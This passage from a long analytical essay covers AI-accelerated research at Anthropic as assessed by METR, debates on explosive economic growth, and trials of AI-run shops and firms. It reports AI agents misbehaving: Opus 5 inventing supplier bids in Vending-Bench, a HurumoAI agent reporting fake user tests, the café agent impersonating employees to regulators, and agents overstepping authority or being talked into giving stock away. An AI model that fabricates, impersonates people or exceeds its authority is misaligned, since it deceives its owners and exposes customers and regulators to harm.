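They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On their estimates, the product exceeds 1 if a one-point gain in the index makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, Anthropic staff went from getting little or no measurable benefit from AI to reporting that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly, that gain is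 about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), a little under 60% of the required 15%.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, which would make the true loop even weaker. But an average over 16 points can hide a sharp rise at the end, and each point probably adds more now than it did in early 2025. Two of the economists later cautioned in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was very loose and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

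### How a shortage of computing power could stop the loop

An AI researcher that thinks of a better training method still has to test it, and large tests need many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a company added a million AI researchers but no chips, the researchers would wait a long time to run their experiments. They could use that time to choose better experiments, but nobody knows how far thinking can replace testing. An attempt to estimate this from companies' spending was inconclusive.

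AI developers may also need more chips for training before they can benefit from new algorithms. Many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which it stays at T² unless computing power increases.

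The loop could also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several experts think AI is still collecting only the low-hanging fruit. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can make almost free, and half from one it can't improve, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. AI progress would speed up for a while, then slow down again. It would speed up again only once AI could improve the other half.

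A successful AI company can use its revenue to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because people have to build factories, data centres and power stations.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Its assessments changed quickly during 2026. In July, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that the model did not cross the threshold. In the September card for Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

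The doubled pace METR found in November was even faster. METR based this estimate on benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

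Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In the card for its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers a single model, while the filing covers where the company's research is heading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

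Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

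Employees with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, far above the measured speed-up of 1.9 times. If both figures were accurate and described the same period, the speed-up formula would imply that AI had accelerated only about half of the work. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the 12 may be too high. But Demirer and colleagues also found a large gap between personal productivity and final results among programmers.

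A doubled pace could be a single step up to a higher, steady speed, or it could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace rises again with each new generation of models. One year of data can't separate the two. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound. AI development could cross that threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and it could also progress rapidly without crossing it. Measuring the strength of the feedback loop is therefore more useful than waiting for the speed to change.

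### Explosive growth and its sceptics

Faster progress in AI would not automatically make the rest of the economy grow faster. The debate over explosive growth is about whether the world economy could grow roughly 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does today.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly. An economy can use its output to build more factories, but not more human workers. If AI and robots did the workers' jobs, the economy could build more of them, and the extra output would pay for still more. Some of the AI workers would do research that made all the others more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they did not have high confidence in their conclusion.

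Full automation alone would not make growth explosive. If machines did everything, output would grow in step with the stock of machines. Jones and Tonetti start their model with capital worth 2.5 years of output, investment of 20% of output a year and depreciation of 5%, so the stock grows by only 3% a year (20/2.5 − 5). It would grow by 30% if, for example, society invested half of its output and machines produced 70% of their own value each year instead of 40%. Rapid research could make machines that productive, so the case for explosive growth depends heavily on the ideas production function.

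Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

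In the first future, an economy that will one day automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will, so we can't tell from past growth figures whether the last weak links will disappear.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to the economists' emphasis on these bottlenecks. The two sides also differ about timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation much sooner than Jones does. The second simulation shows that explosive growth is possible even with weak links. Whether it arrives within decades depends on how soon machines can do jobs such as wiring a house or looking after small children, and progress in coding is weak evidence of when they will.

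Sceptics can point to the small effects so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. Jones and Tonetti review forecasts that AI will add from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. These numbers are good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen if AI could do nearly every task, because large gains come late when weak links limit output.

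### Decades of technology in a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that decades of technological progress could happen within a few years. AI's research effort can grow much faster than the number of human scientists, so once it matched human effort, it would soon far exceed it. Courts, parliaments and regulators would still work at roughly their present pace, so they would have to deal with many new technologies at once.

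Fitting thirty years of progress into three would require research to run ten times as fast. According to the speed-up formula, at least 90% of the work would have to be automated, and nearly 95% if AI is 20 times as fast as people. The ideas production function also requires more research effort. If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology now improves by 1% a year, effort would have to start at ten times today's level and reach about 25 times by the end, because ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

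A 25-fold increase in thinking is plausible because people can copy the software that does it. Increasing experiments that much is far harder, and some laboratory and clinical work can't go faster at all. Progress would therefore speed up very unevenly, and a decade's worth of new algorithms in one year is much easier to believe than a decade's worth of new medicines. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first rapid gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, with slower progress in messier fields.

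The claim about institutions holds up better. If technology advanced at ten times the present pace, a parliament that needed three years to pass a law would fall behind by what is now thirty years of progress. But slow institutions can also hold technology back. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. New drugs and power stations also need approval, so they can't spread much faster than regulators allow.

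An AI company needs no such permission to use a new model in its own research. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At twice its old pace, the company would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 22 weeks. Institutions under pressure may also lower their standards instead of slowing anything down, much as the software firm did when it let a third of its code changes through without human review.

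AI could also help institutions get through paperwork faster, by drafting rules or examining applications. But elections, public consultation and appeals take time partly so that people can object.

Some of the dangers could arrive before most of the growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that large economic gains require automating nearly all the weak links, while breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if the economy is still growing at its usual rate.

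## How an AI-run business works and what trials have shown

New technology adds to growth only once firms use it, so it matters whether AI can run a firm, not just do research. The best-known public trials have been small: some vending machines, a gift shop, a café and a software start-up. None has yet been shown to earn a steady profit without people stepping in. But in a simulation, similar models turn $500 into more than $11,000 in a year, and the real trials help explain the difference.

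### The parts of an AI-run business

The central component is a lead agent, a language model with standing instructions such as "run the shop at a profit". It works in a loop. When a customer's message arrives or a reminder the agent set comes due, the scaffold passes it to the model with some of the firm's records. The model writes a reply or uses a tool, the scaffold returns the result, and the loop repeats until nothing is left to do.

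Other agents can take over particular jobs. One might design products while another sets sales targets, and they coordinate by sending each other messages. They are often copies of the same model with different instructions and tools.

Memory is a weak point because a few months of trading produce far more text than a model can usefully read at once. The agent has to search the notes that its scaffold has saved, and it may never look for a rule if the current conversation contains no sign that the rule exists.

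An AI agent running a business communicates with people outside it by email, telephone and web browser. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, also watches the shop through security cameras and pays with a corporate card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Other developers give their agents less access to money. *Project Vend* (2025) explains that in the later part of Anthropic's vending-machine trial, the company gave the shopkeeping agent no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

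People do the work that the AI doesn't, which is quite a lot at Andon Market. Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained permits, and it sorts out the staff's pay if Luna cancels a shift, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a separate program that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule.

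### One product from request to accounts

Suppose someone at Anthropic wants an engraved tungsten cube, a heavy desk ornament that was oddly popular with the staff. In the later version of the vending business, the order would go roughly like this:

| Step | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read the message and record the order in customer-management software | Ask for the cube |
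| Research | Compare suppliers, prices and delivery times in a web browser | Nothing |
| Pricing | Add a profit margin and quote a price and a date | Accept, or haggle |
| Payment | Send the customer a payment link before ordering | Pay |
| Purchase | Choose a supplier and ask for approval | Approve the order and pay the supplier |
| Delivery | Keep track of the order | Unpack the cube, engrave it and hand it over |
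| Accounts | Record what the cube cost and compare sales with the target | Step in if something has gone wrong |

Apart from the customer, people are needed only for the purchase and the delivery. Anthropic could already automate the purchase by connecting the agent to a bank account, but it chose not to, and automating the delivery would require a robot.

Agents can make their most expensive mistakes when setting prices and handling complaints. If a cube costs $40 and the business requires a 50% margin, the price must be at least $80. If a customer talks the agent into a 25% discount on that price, the business still makes a $20 profit. But if the agent refunds the full $80 and lets the customer keep the cube, the business loses $40.

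### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the first of these machines in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom in 2025. A Claude model that they called Claudius ran the shop. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost because employees goaded it, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents were good at small tasks but often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold credits towards future purchases at its happy-hour price, which was in effect a loan on terrible terms. A customer had also persuaded it to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and it seemed to prioritise raising these scores over making a profit.

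For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Anthropic also added two more AI agents. Clothius designed T-shirts, stress balls and other merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets and approved financial decisions.

Cash was a poor chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the whole night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money in spite of Cash.

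Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In a message that Anthropic published, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25. That figure is $63.55 too low, a small error but one that nobody would expect from a spreadsheet.

A second agent is a weak check on the first if both have the same faults, and Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Clothius was more useful, partly because it had a separate job, according to Anthropic. It even made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, with help from a laser engraver that Andon Labs bought.

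Requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. It used to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After Anthropic told it to research both before replying, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

By the end of the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions without a clear break between the two phases. Its employees were also getting tired of repeatedly asking Claudius for discounts.

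Even the improved agents were easy to fool. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, Cash agreed that the business would pay the difference if the market price rose. A 1958 American law bans onion futures, and the deal stopped only because another employee knew this. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

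Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. They talked their machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Andon Market

Andon Market is a more serious test because it has human employees and rent to pay. The agent, Luna, designed the brand, set the opening hours and commissioned a mural. It held about 20 job interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each by video call, with its camera off. In one week, by its own account in *On Running a Real Business*, it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, as well as deals to sell art on consignment.

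The shop's bank balance fell by about $39,000 in five months, from $100,000 in March 2026 to $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which cites *Time*. The balance is only a rough guide to how the business is doing, because it excludes unsold stock and any bills that Andon Labs pays directly.

Much of the difficulty is the rent. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the lease costs $7,500 a month, which is about $250 a day. Luna calculated early on that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. A human manager might also have struggled to sell enough candles and books to reach that in the first few months, and nobody has run a similar human-managed shop for comparison.

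Some of the mistakes are harder to attribute to the location. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones up for sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently after getting stuck in an alphabetical country menu. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

In June, two digital psychiatry researchers, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs from the shop. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone there, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the human assistant to take payment. Torous and Noorily spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent broken payment links and contradictory instructions and sometimes did not reply. When the mugs arrived, they were broken.

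### The first dismissal

Andon Labs announced on 14 August that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. According to the logs, people played a much larger part in the dismissal than that description suggests.

According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. One employee then began to arrive late almost every day and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday. Luna excused each incident. When the employee promised one day to arrive by 10:45, Luna replied that the first hour was always quiet, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

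Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it but proposed only a verbal warning, because it had no record of earlier disciplinary action. Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the record again and recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs approved and carried out.

People therefore supplied both the reminder and the fact that changed the outcome from a warning to a dismissal. This looks more like level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where an agent takes advice from its user, than level 4, at which Luna seems to handle everyday matters. The Next Web reports that Luna had been issuing warnings for months, which is hard to reconcile with the logs that Mint quotes.

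Luna also kept incomplete records, formally logging only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarised an article in The Decoder. Better search would not fix this, because an agent can't look up something it never wrote down.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He took the episode as evidence that AI managers are not especially ruthless, but one case is only weak evidence. Leniency of this kind can also be unfair, because an employee whose boss keeps replying "no problem" has little reason to think the job is at risk.

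Luna did act when the same employee sent a message about leaving the shop during a shift. It told them to stop and come straight back, checked the front-door camera and reported the incident to its human board. Luna may have responded differently because this message described an emergency that needed an immediate answer, whereas the lateness was a pattern across many messages, each easy to excuse.

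Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and concluded that most would have made the same decision. This makes it less likely that the recommendation was a quirk of Claude Opus 4.8, the model Luna was running on. The replay tested only the decision to dismiss, not the months of inaction before it, so it doesn't show whether another model would have noticed the problem earlier. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

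### Andon Café and the need for a human identity

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona set up electricity and internet contracts and got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah. It also handled the hiring of a barista, from the job advertisement to the offer.

Its purchasing was less successful. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

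Someone who had stood in the kitchen would not have made these mistakes. Mona's only information about the café was text, and it apparently didn't check its plans against a list of the equipment. The missing check should be easy to fix with a procedure like the one that made Claudius research its prices.

Proving who is responsible for the business is a harder problem. Swedish banks and public authorities rely heavily on BankID, an electronic identity issued to individuals, and software can't hold one. In its first two weeks, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Even if the employees would have agreed to help, a regulator needs to know whether the named person has read the application and will take responsibility for it.

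The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, over those two weeks. This appears to be revenue before rent, wages and ingredients, so PYMNTS' claim that business "boomed" is premature. News coverage had also given people in Stockholm a reason to visit besides the coffee.

### HurumoAI and Pion

A software company has no physical stock to manage, so it should suit AI agents better than a shop. The journalist Evan Ratliff tried this in 2025 with HurumoAI, a start-up in which he was the only human founder and AI agents held the other executive posts and made up most of the staff. He described the experience in *Wired* and in his podcast *Shell Game*.

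The agents helped produce a working web application that browses the internet for people who want to procrastinate. They also made things up constantly. The agent serving as chief technology officer phoned Ratliff to report user tests and performance improvements that had never happened. Because the scaffold saved summaries of what each agent said, an invented achievement could enter an agent's memory, and the agent could later treat it as fact.

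Like Luna, the agents at HurumoAI did very little until something prompted them. Once they started, they had trouble stopping. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, they exchanged so many messages planning it that they used up their prepaid credit. He had to limit how many times each agent could speak in a meeting. Because HurumoAI made a software product instead of running a shop, it avoided the physical errors, but it still had the problems with memory, honesty and initiative, though the models of 2025 were weaker than today's.

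More trials may follow, because in September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform, Pion, to other people. Those trials could cover a range of businesses whose owners actually want to make money, rather than just a handful of shops. It is less clear who would do the work that Andon Labs' staff do behind the scenes at their own shop, since an owner who has handed a business to an AI agent is unlikely to spend the day reading its logs.

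### A simulated year of vending machines

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs also built, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and spends a simulated year finding suppliers, negotiating, setting prices and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI, the second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five runs.

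According to TechFeed, a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can stay organised over a long period, which agents seemed unable to do when running the earlier vending machines.

Scores have risen a lot, though not steadily. Futurism reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance. Two months later, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to a competition between machines, but it comes from the single-player version of the test.

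Some of the profit is suspect because Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers. A real supplier who found out might refuse to sell to the business again. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8, so deception may explain at least part of the difference between the two models' scores.

### Why the shops do worse than the simulation

An agent that multiplies its money 22-fold in a simulation may still be unable to manage a gift shop. One possible reason is that the simulation repeatedly prompts the agent for its next move. Each simulated day, it has another chance to check its stock and cash, the few numbers that its score depends on. In a real shop, nothing prompts the agent to compare the last month of staff arrival times with a handbook.

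This is partly an engineering problem. A scheduled task could make Luna review attendance every Monday, just as Claudius had to research every price. Such checks are easy to add, but someone has to think of them in advance, and a good manager also notices problems nobody anticipated.

Another part of the gap comes from models' eagerness to please. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful also makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. That can't be the whole explanation, since models from the same family have cheated suppliers in the simulation. Instructions probably matter too. Vending-Bench rewards only the final balance, while Andon Labs told Mona to be friendly and easygoing as well as profitable. Models may also behave differently towards people they think are real.

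The simulation doesn't include identity checks or goods that break in the post, and it can't include every trick that an engineer might try on the agent. Anthropic ran Project Vend partly because simulations leave out so many of these surprises.

The comparison is also unfair to the shops in some ways. Andon Market pays rent in San Francisco and employs people, while a simulated vending machine does neither. The dismissal involved Opus 4.8, which also did relatively poorly in the simulation, and there is no public account of how a shop would do if Opus 5 ran it throughout. The result is equally consistent with steady improvement in the models and with obstacles that better models alone won't remove.

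### What small shops cannot show

Andon Labs' business is testing AI, so it has less to lose from a failed shop than an ordinary retailer would. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) calls Andon Market a shop with no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. Petersson, one of the founders, has said that failures in the experiment are fine because they show how far away full automation is, and the company says it never expected a profit.

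The publicity makes the results harder to interpret. It attracts curious customers, who raise sales, and pranksters, who make the agents look more gullible than they would with ordinary customers. The effect can fade quickly. According to Slashdot, an SFGate reporter who visited Andon Market in September found no customers. Odd mistakes are also more newsworthy than correct orders, so readers of the news are likely to underestimate how much routine work the agents get right.

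This evidence tells us little about a firm that works entirely on computers. Petersson expects AI-run firms to be "bottlenecked by physical labour", but a software firm would largely avoid this. It could write a product, run automated tests, release it and see within hours whether customers were using it. Its agents could do far more of the work in areas where models are already strong. However, the study of GitHub developers is a reason for caution, because much more code led to only slightly more finished software.

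An agent running a trading firm would get clearer feedback than one running a shop, because its results would arrive quickly and be measured in money. It would also have no customers to please. But whoever takes the other side of a trade may be looking for the kind of weakness that Anthropic's staff found in Claudius. Mistakes could also do more damage. When Luna ordered 1,000 seat covers instead of one, they took up shelf space in the shop, but a trading firm that made the same mistake with its orders could lose all its capital before anyone could check the log.

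## How firms would differ if AI did all their work

Andon Market has an AI manager but otherwise works much like any other shop. A company with only AI workers could be organised very differently. Its owners could copy a good employee overnight, or have one system read everything the company writes down. Some economists expect this to produce enormous firms, while others expect it to favour small ones. The reasons firms exist help explain this disagreement.

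### Why firms exist and what limits their size

A market can coordinate production without firms. Someone who wanted to make chairs could buy wood, pay a carpenter for each chair and a driver for each delivery, and sign a new contract every time. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) explained that people rarely work like this because they would have to find out prices and negotiate every deal, and they often can't say in advance exactly what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this. The carpenter agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, so the employer can decide the details later.

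Management has costs too, which is why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm takes on more activities, of more kinds and in more places, its managers make more mistakes and each new activity is harder to organise. According to Coase, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

Managers also make mistakes because they don't know what their staff know. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Statistics leave out such details, so a central planner never sees them. Prices partly solve the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the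 metal. Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy, but the head office of a large company has a milder version of the same problem.

Information also gets lost as it passes through a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how these losses add up and limit a firm's size. If each layer of management passes on 90% of what matters, a chief executive six layers above the shop floor learns only about 53% of it (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) uses a simulation in which the quality of communication changes over time to argue that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulation, though many people who have worked in large organisations will recognise the problem.

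### Copying a trained worker

Dwarkesh argues that AI would remove many of these limits. He developed his essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the case for explosive growth. The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can, and even then he is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work. Its claims are partly independent, so some could be right even if the overall picture is wrong.

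A trained model is a file, so a company with one excellent AI engineer could run a thousand copies of it without the cost and delay of recruiting and training each one. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to different projects. This works only if the skill is in the model and its notes, rather than in personal contacts or a reputation with customers, and if the company has enough similar work for all the copies. Dwarkesh mentions the early PayPal team as one that would be worth copying, but PayPal also had good timing, which copying the team would not reproduce.

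Suppose a company needs 100 specialists. Recruiting and training a person costs $100,000, and employing them costs $200,000 a year. Training one AI specialist costs $20 million. Each copy does one person's work and runs nonstop on four AI chips, which rent for $3 an hour each. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Cost | People | Copies of one AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training, for 100 | $10 million | $20 million |
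| One year's work, for 100 | $20 million | $10.5 million |
| First-year total, for 100 | $30 million | $30.5 million |
| First-year total, for 1,000 | $300 million | $125 million |

With 100 specialists, the two options cost almost the same in the first year. The AI is much cheaper after that, or if the company needs 1,000 specialists, because the company pays for the training only once. But if the rent for chips tripled, 100 copies would cost $31.5 million a year to run, and people would be cheaper. The AI would also lose its advantage if the work changed so fast that the AI needed another $20 million of training every year.

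Dwarkesh asks what would happen if Google had a million AI software engineers. On the same assumptions, they would need four million chips and cost about $105 billion a year. He accepts that computing power would be the limit, and expects companies to spend most where decisions matter most. He thinks it could be worth Google spending $100 billion a year just to run its AI chief executive. For routine jobs, a company could lower the bill through distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. But if every company wanted to copy its best workers at once, chip rents would rise.

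### Sharing what one copy learns

When a human employee discovers a better way to do something, colleagues have to hear about it and learn it, and the knowledge may be lost when that person leaves. Dwarkesh imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and then absorbs what they have learned. It might do this through written summaries, the numerical representations that models use internally, or direct changes to its weights. The company would save years of training and avoid many misunderstandings.

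For this to work, developers need a way to add a lesson without damaging what the model already knows. They also need to tell good lessons from bad ones, because a false belief would spread as easily as a true one. If HurumoAI had merged everything its agents learned, then by the next morning every agent could have believed in user tests that one of them had made up. Some lessons must also stay separate. A law firm could not let the copy advising one client use secrets learned by the copy advising a competitor.

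### A leader that can read everything

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about most of the company through filtered reports and meetings. Dwarkesh suggests that an AI in Pichai's place could study every customer conversation and engineering decision, while copies of it replaced the company's 30,000 middle managers. Information would pass through fewer layers, and all decisions could follow a single plan.

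But the AI could only read what somebody had recorded. At Andon Market, Luna never logged most of an employee's late arrivals, so even an AI that read its log perfectly would have missed them. Head office would not know about Hayek's idle machine until a sensor or a worker reported it.

An AI leader would also struggle to read everything its company writes at once. If 200,000 employees each wrote 1,000 words a day, they would produce roughly 270 million tokens. Models could consider at most about a million tokens at one time, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025). With that limit, an AI leader would have to split a day's text into about 270 parts and then combine summaries of them. This would bring back a hierarchy and lose some detail, although the copies writing the summaries would have no career reasons to distort them. Models that can take in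 more text would need fewer summaries, but a company full of AI workers would probably write far more than 200,000 people do.

### What the owners could still find out

A well-informed AI leader benefits the owners only if it acts in their interest. Dwarkesh expects the principal-agent problem between management and shareholders to get worse, and copying weakens one of the usual checks on management. An ordinary company's board can ask the head of finance whether the chief executive's account is true, but if both are copies of the same model, the second answer adds very little evidence.

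The board can also replace a bad chief executive. But once an AI has absorbed most of the company's knowledge, removing the AI could mean losing that knowledge. The owners could require the company to store its knowledge separately, in a form that another model could use. This would be a sensible precaution, even though the company would lose part of the benefit of merging everything into one system.

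Profits and losses would still give the owners some information from outside the company. A company with a foolish plan eventually loses money, however convincing its internal reports are. But this check works much better against incompetence than against dishonesty, since an AI secretly diverting money from a very profitable company could still report good results.

### Shared blind spots and lost variety

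Copying a good worker also copies the worker's faults, much as Project Vend's AI chief executive shared its shopkeeper's tendency to give things away. In a human company, people with different backgrounds sometimes notice what everyone else has missed.

Variety also gives a company more chances to find a good idea. Suppose each of ten product designers has a 20% chance of thinking of a successful product. If they work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they are copies that reason identically, the chance is 20%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, because they would have different instructions and information, and models don't always give the same answer twice.

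A million AI copies with the same memories are much less varied than a million people, and they become more alike the more thoroughly a company merges what they learn. This weakens Dwarkesh's argument that AI firms would innovate faster, which relies on historical evidence that larger populations come up with more ideas.

A company could preserve some variety by using models from several developers or by keeping a few teams separate from the rest, but it would have to pay for more training and accept more misunderstandings. This is probably worthwhile in research or product design, where one unusual idea can pay for many failures. Variety matters less in work such as processing invoices, where everyone is supposed to do the same thing, though even there the company would want a different system to check for errors.

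### Copying a successful firm

Dwarkesh takes his most ambitious claim from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, who can't be duplicated along with the habits that make them work well together. An AI company could copy its entire staff, records and procedures, and start again in another city or industry without building a new organisation from nothing. Investors could also try many slightly different copies, keep the best and copy those again, so that companies would evolve.

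Much of a firm's success may come from things outside the software. A hundred copies of a café's AI manager would still need a hundred kitchens, leases and food permits. They would also need customers, and a second identical café on the same street would mostly take customers from the first. Dwarkesh gives the example of making 100 copies of Elon Musk and giving each one $100 million to start a company in a different industry, which would cost $10 billion even if the copies were free.

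Licensing rules are another obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that pilots, physicians and engineers need licences, so the law could keep people in those jobs even if AI could do the work. A software company has fewer of these problems and would be much easier to copy, but it would still need to find a product that people wanted.

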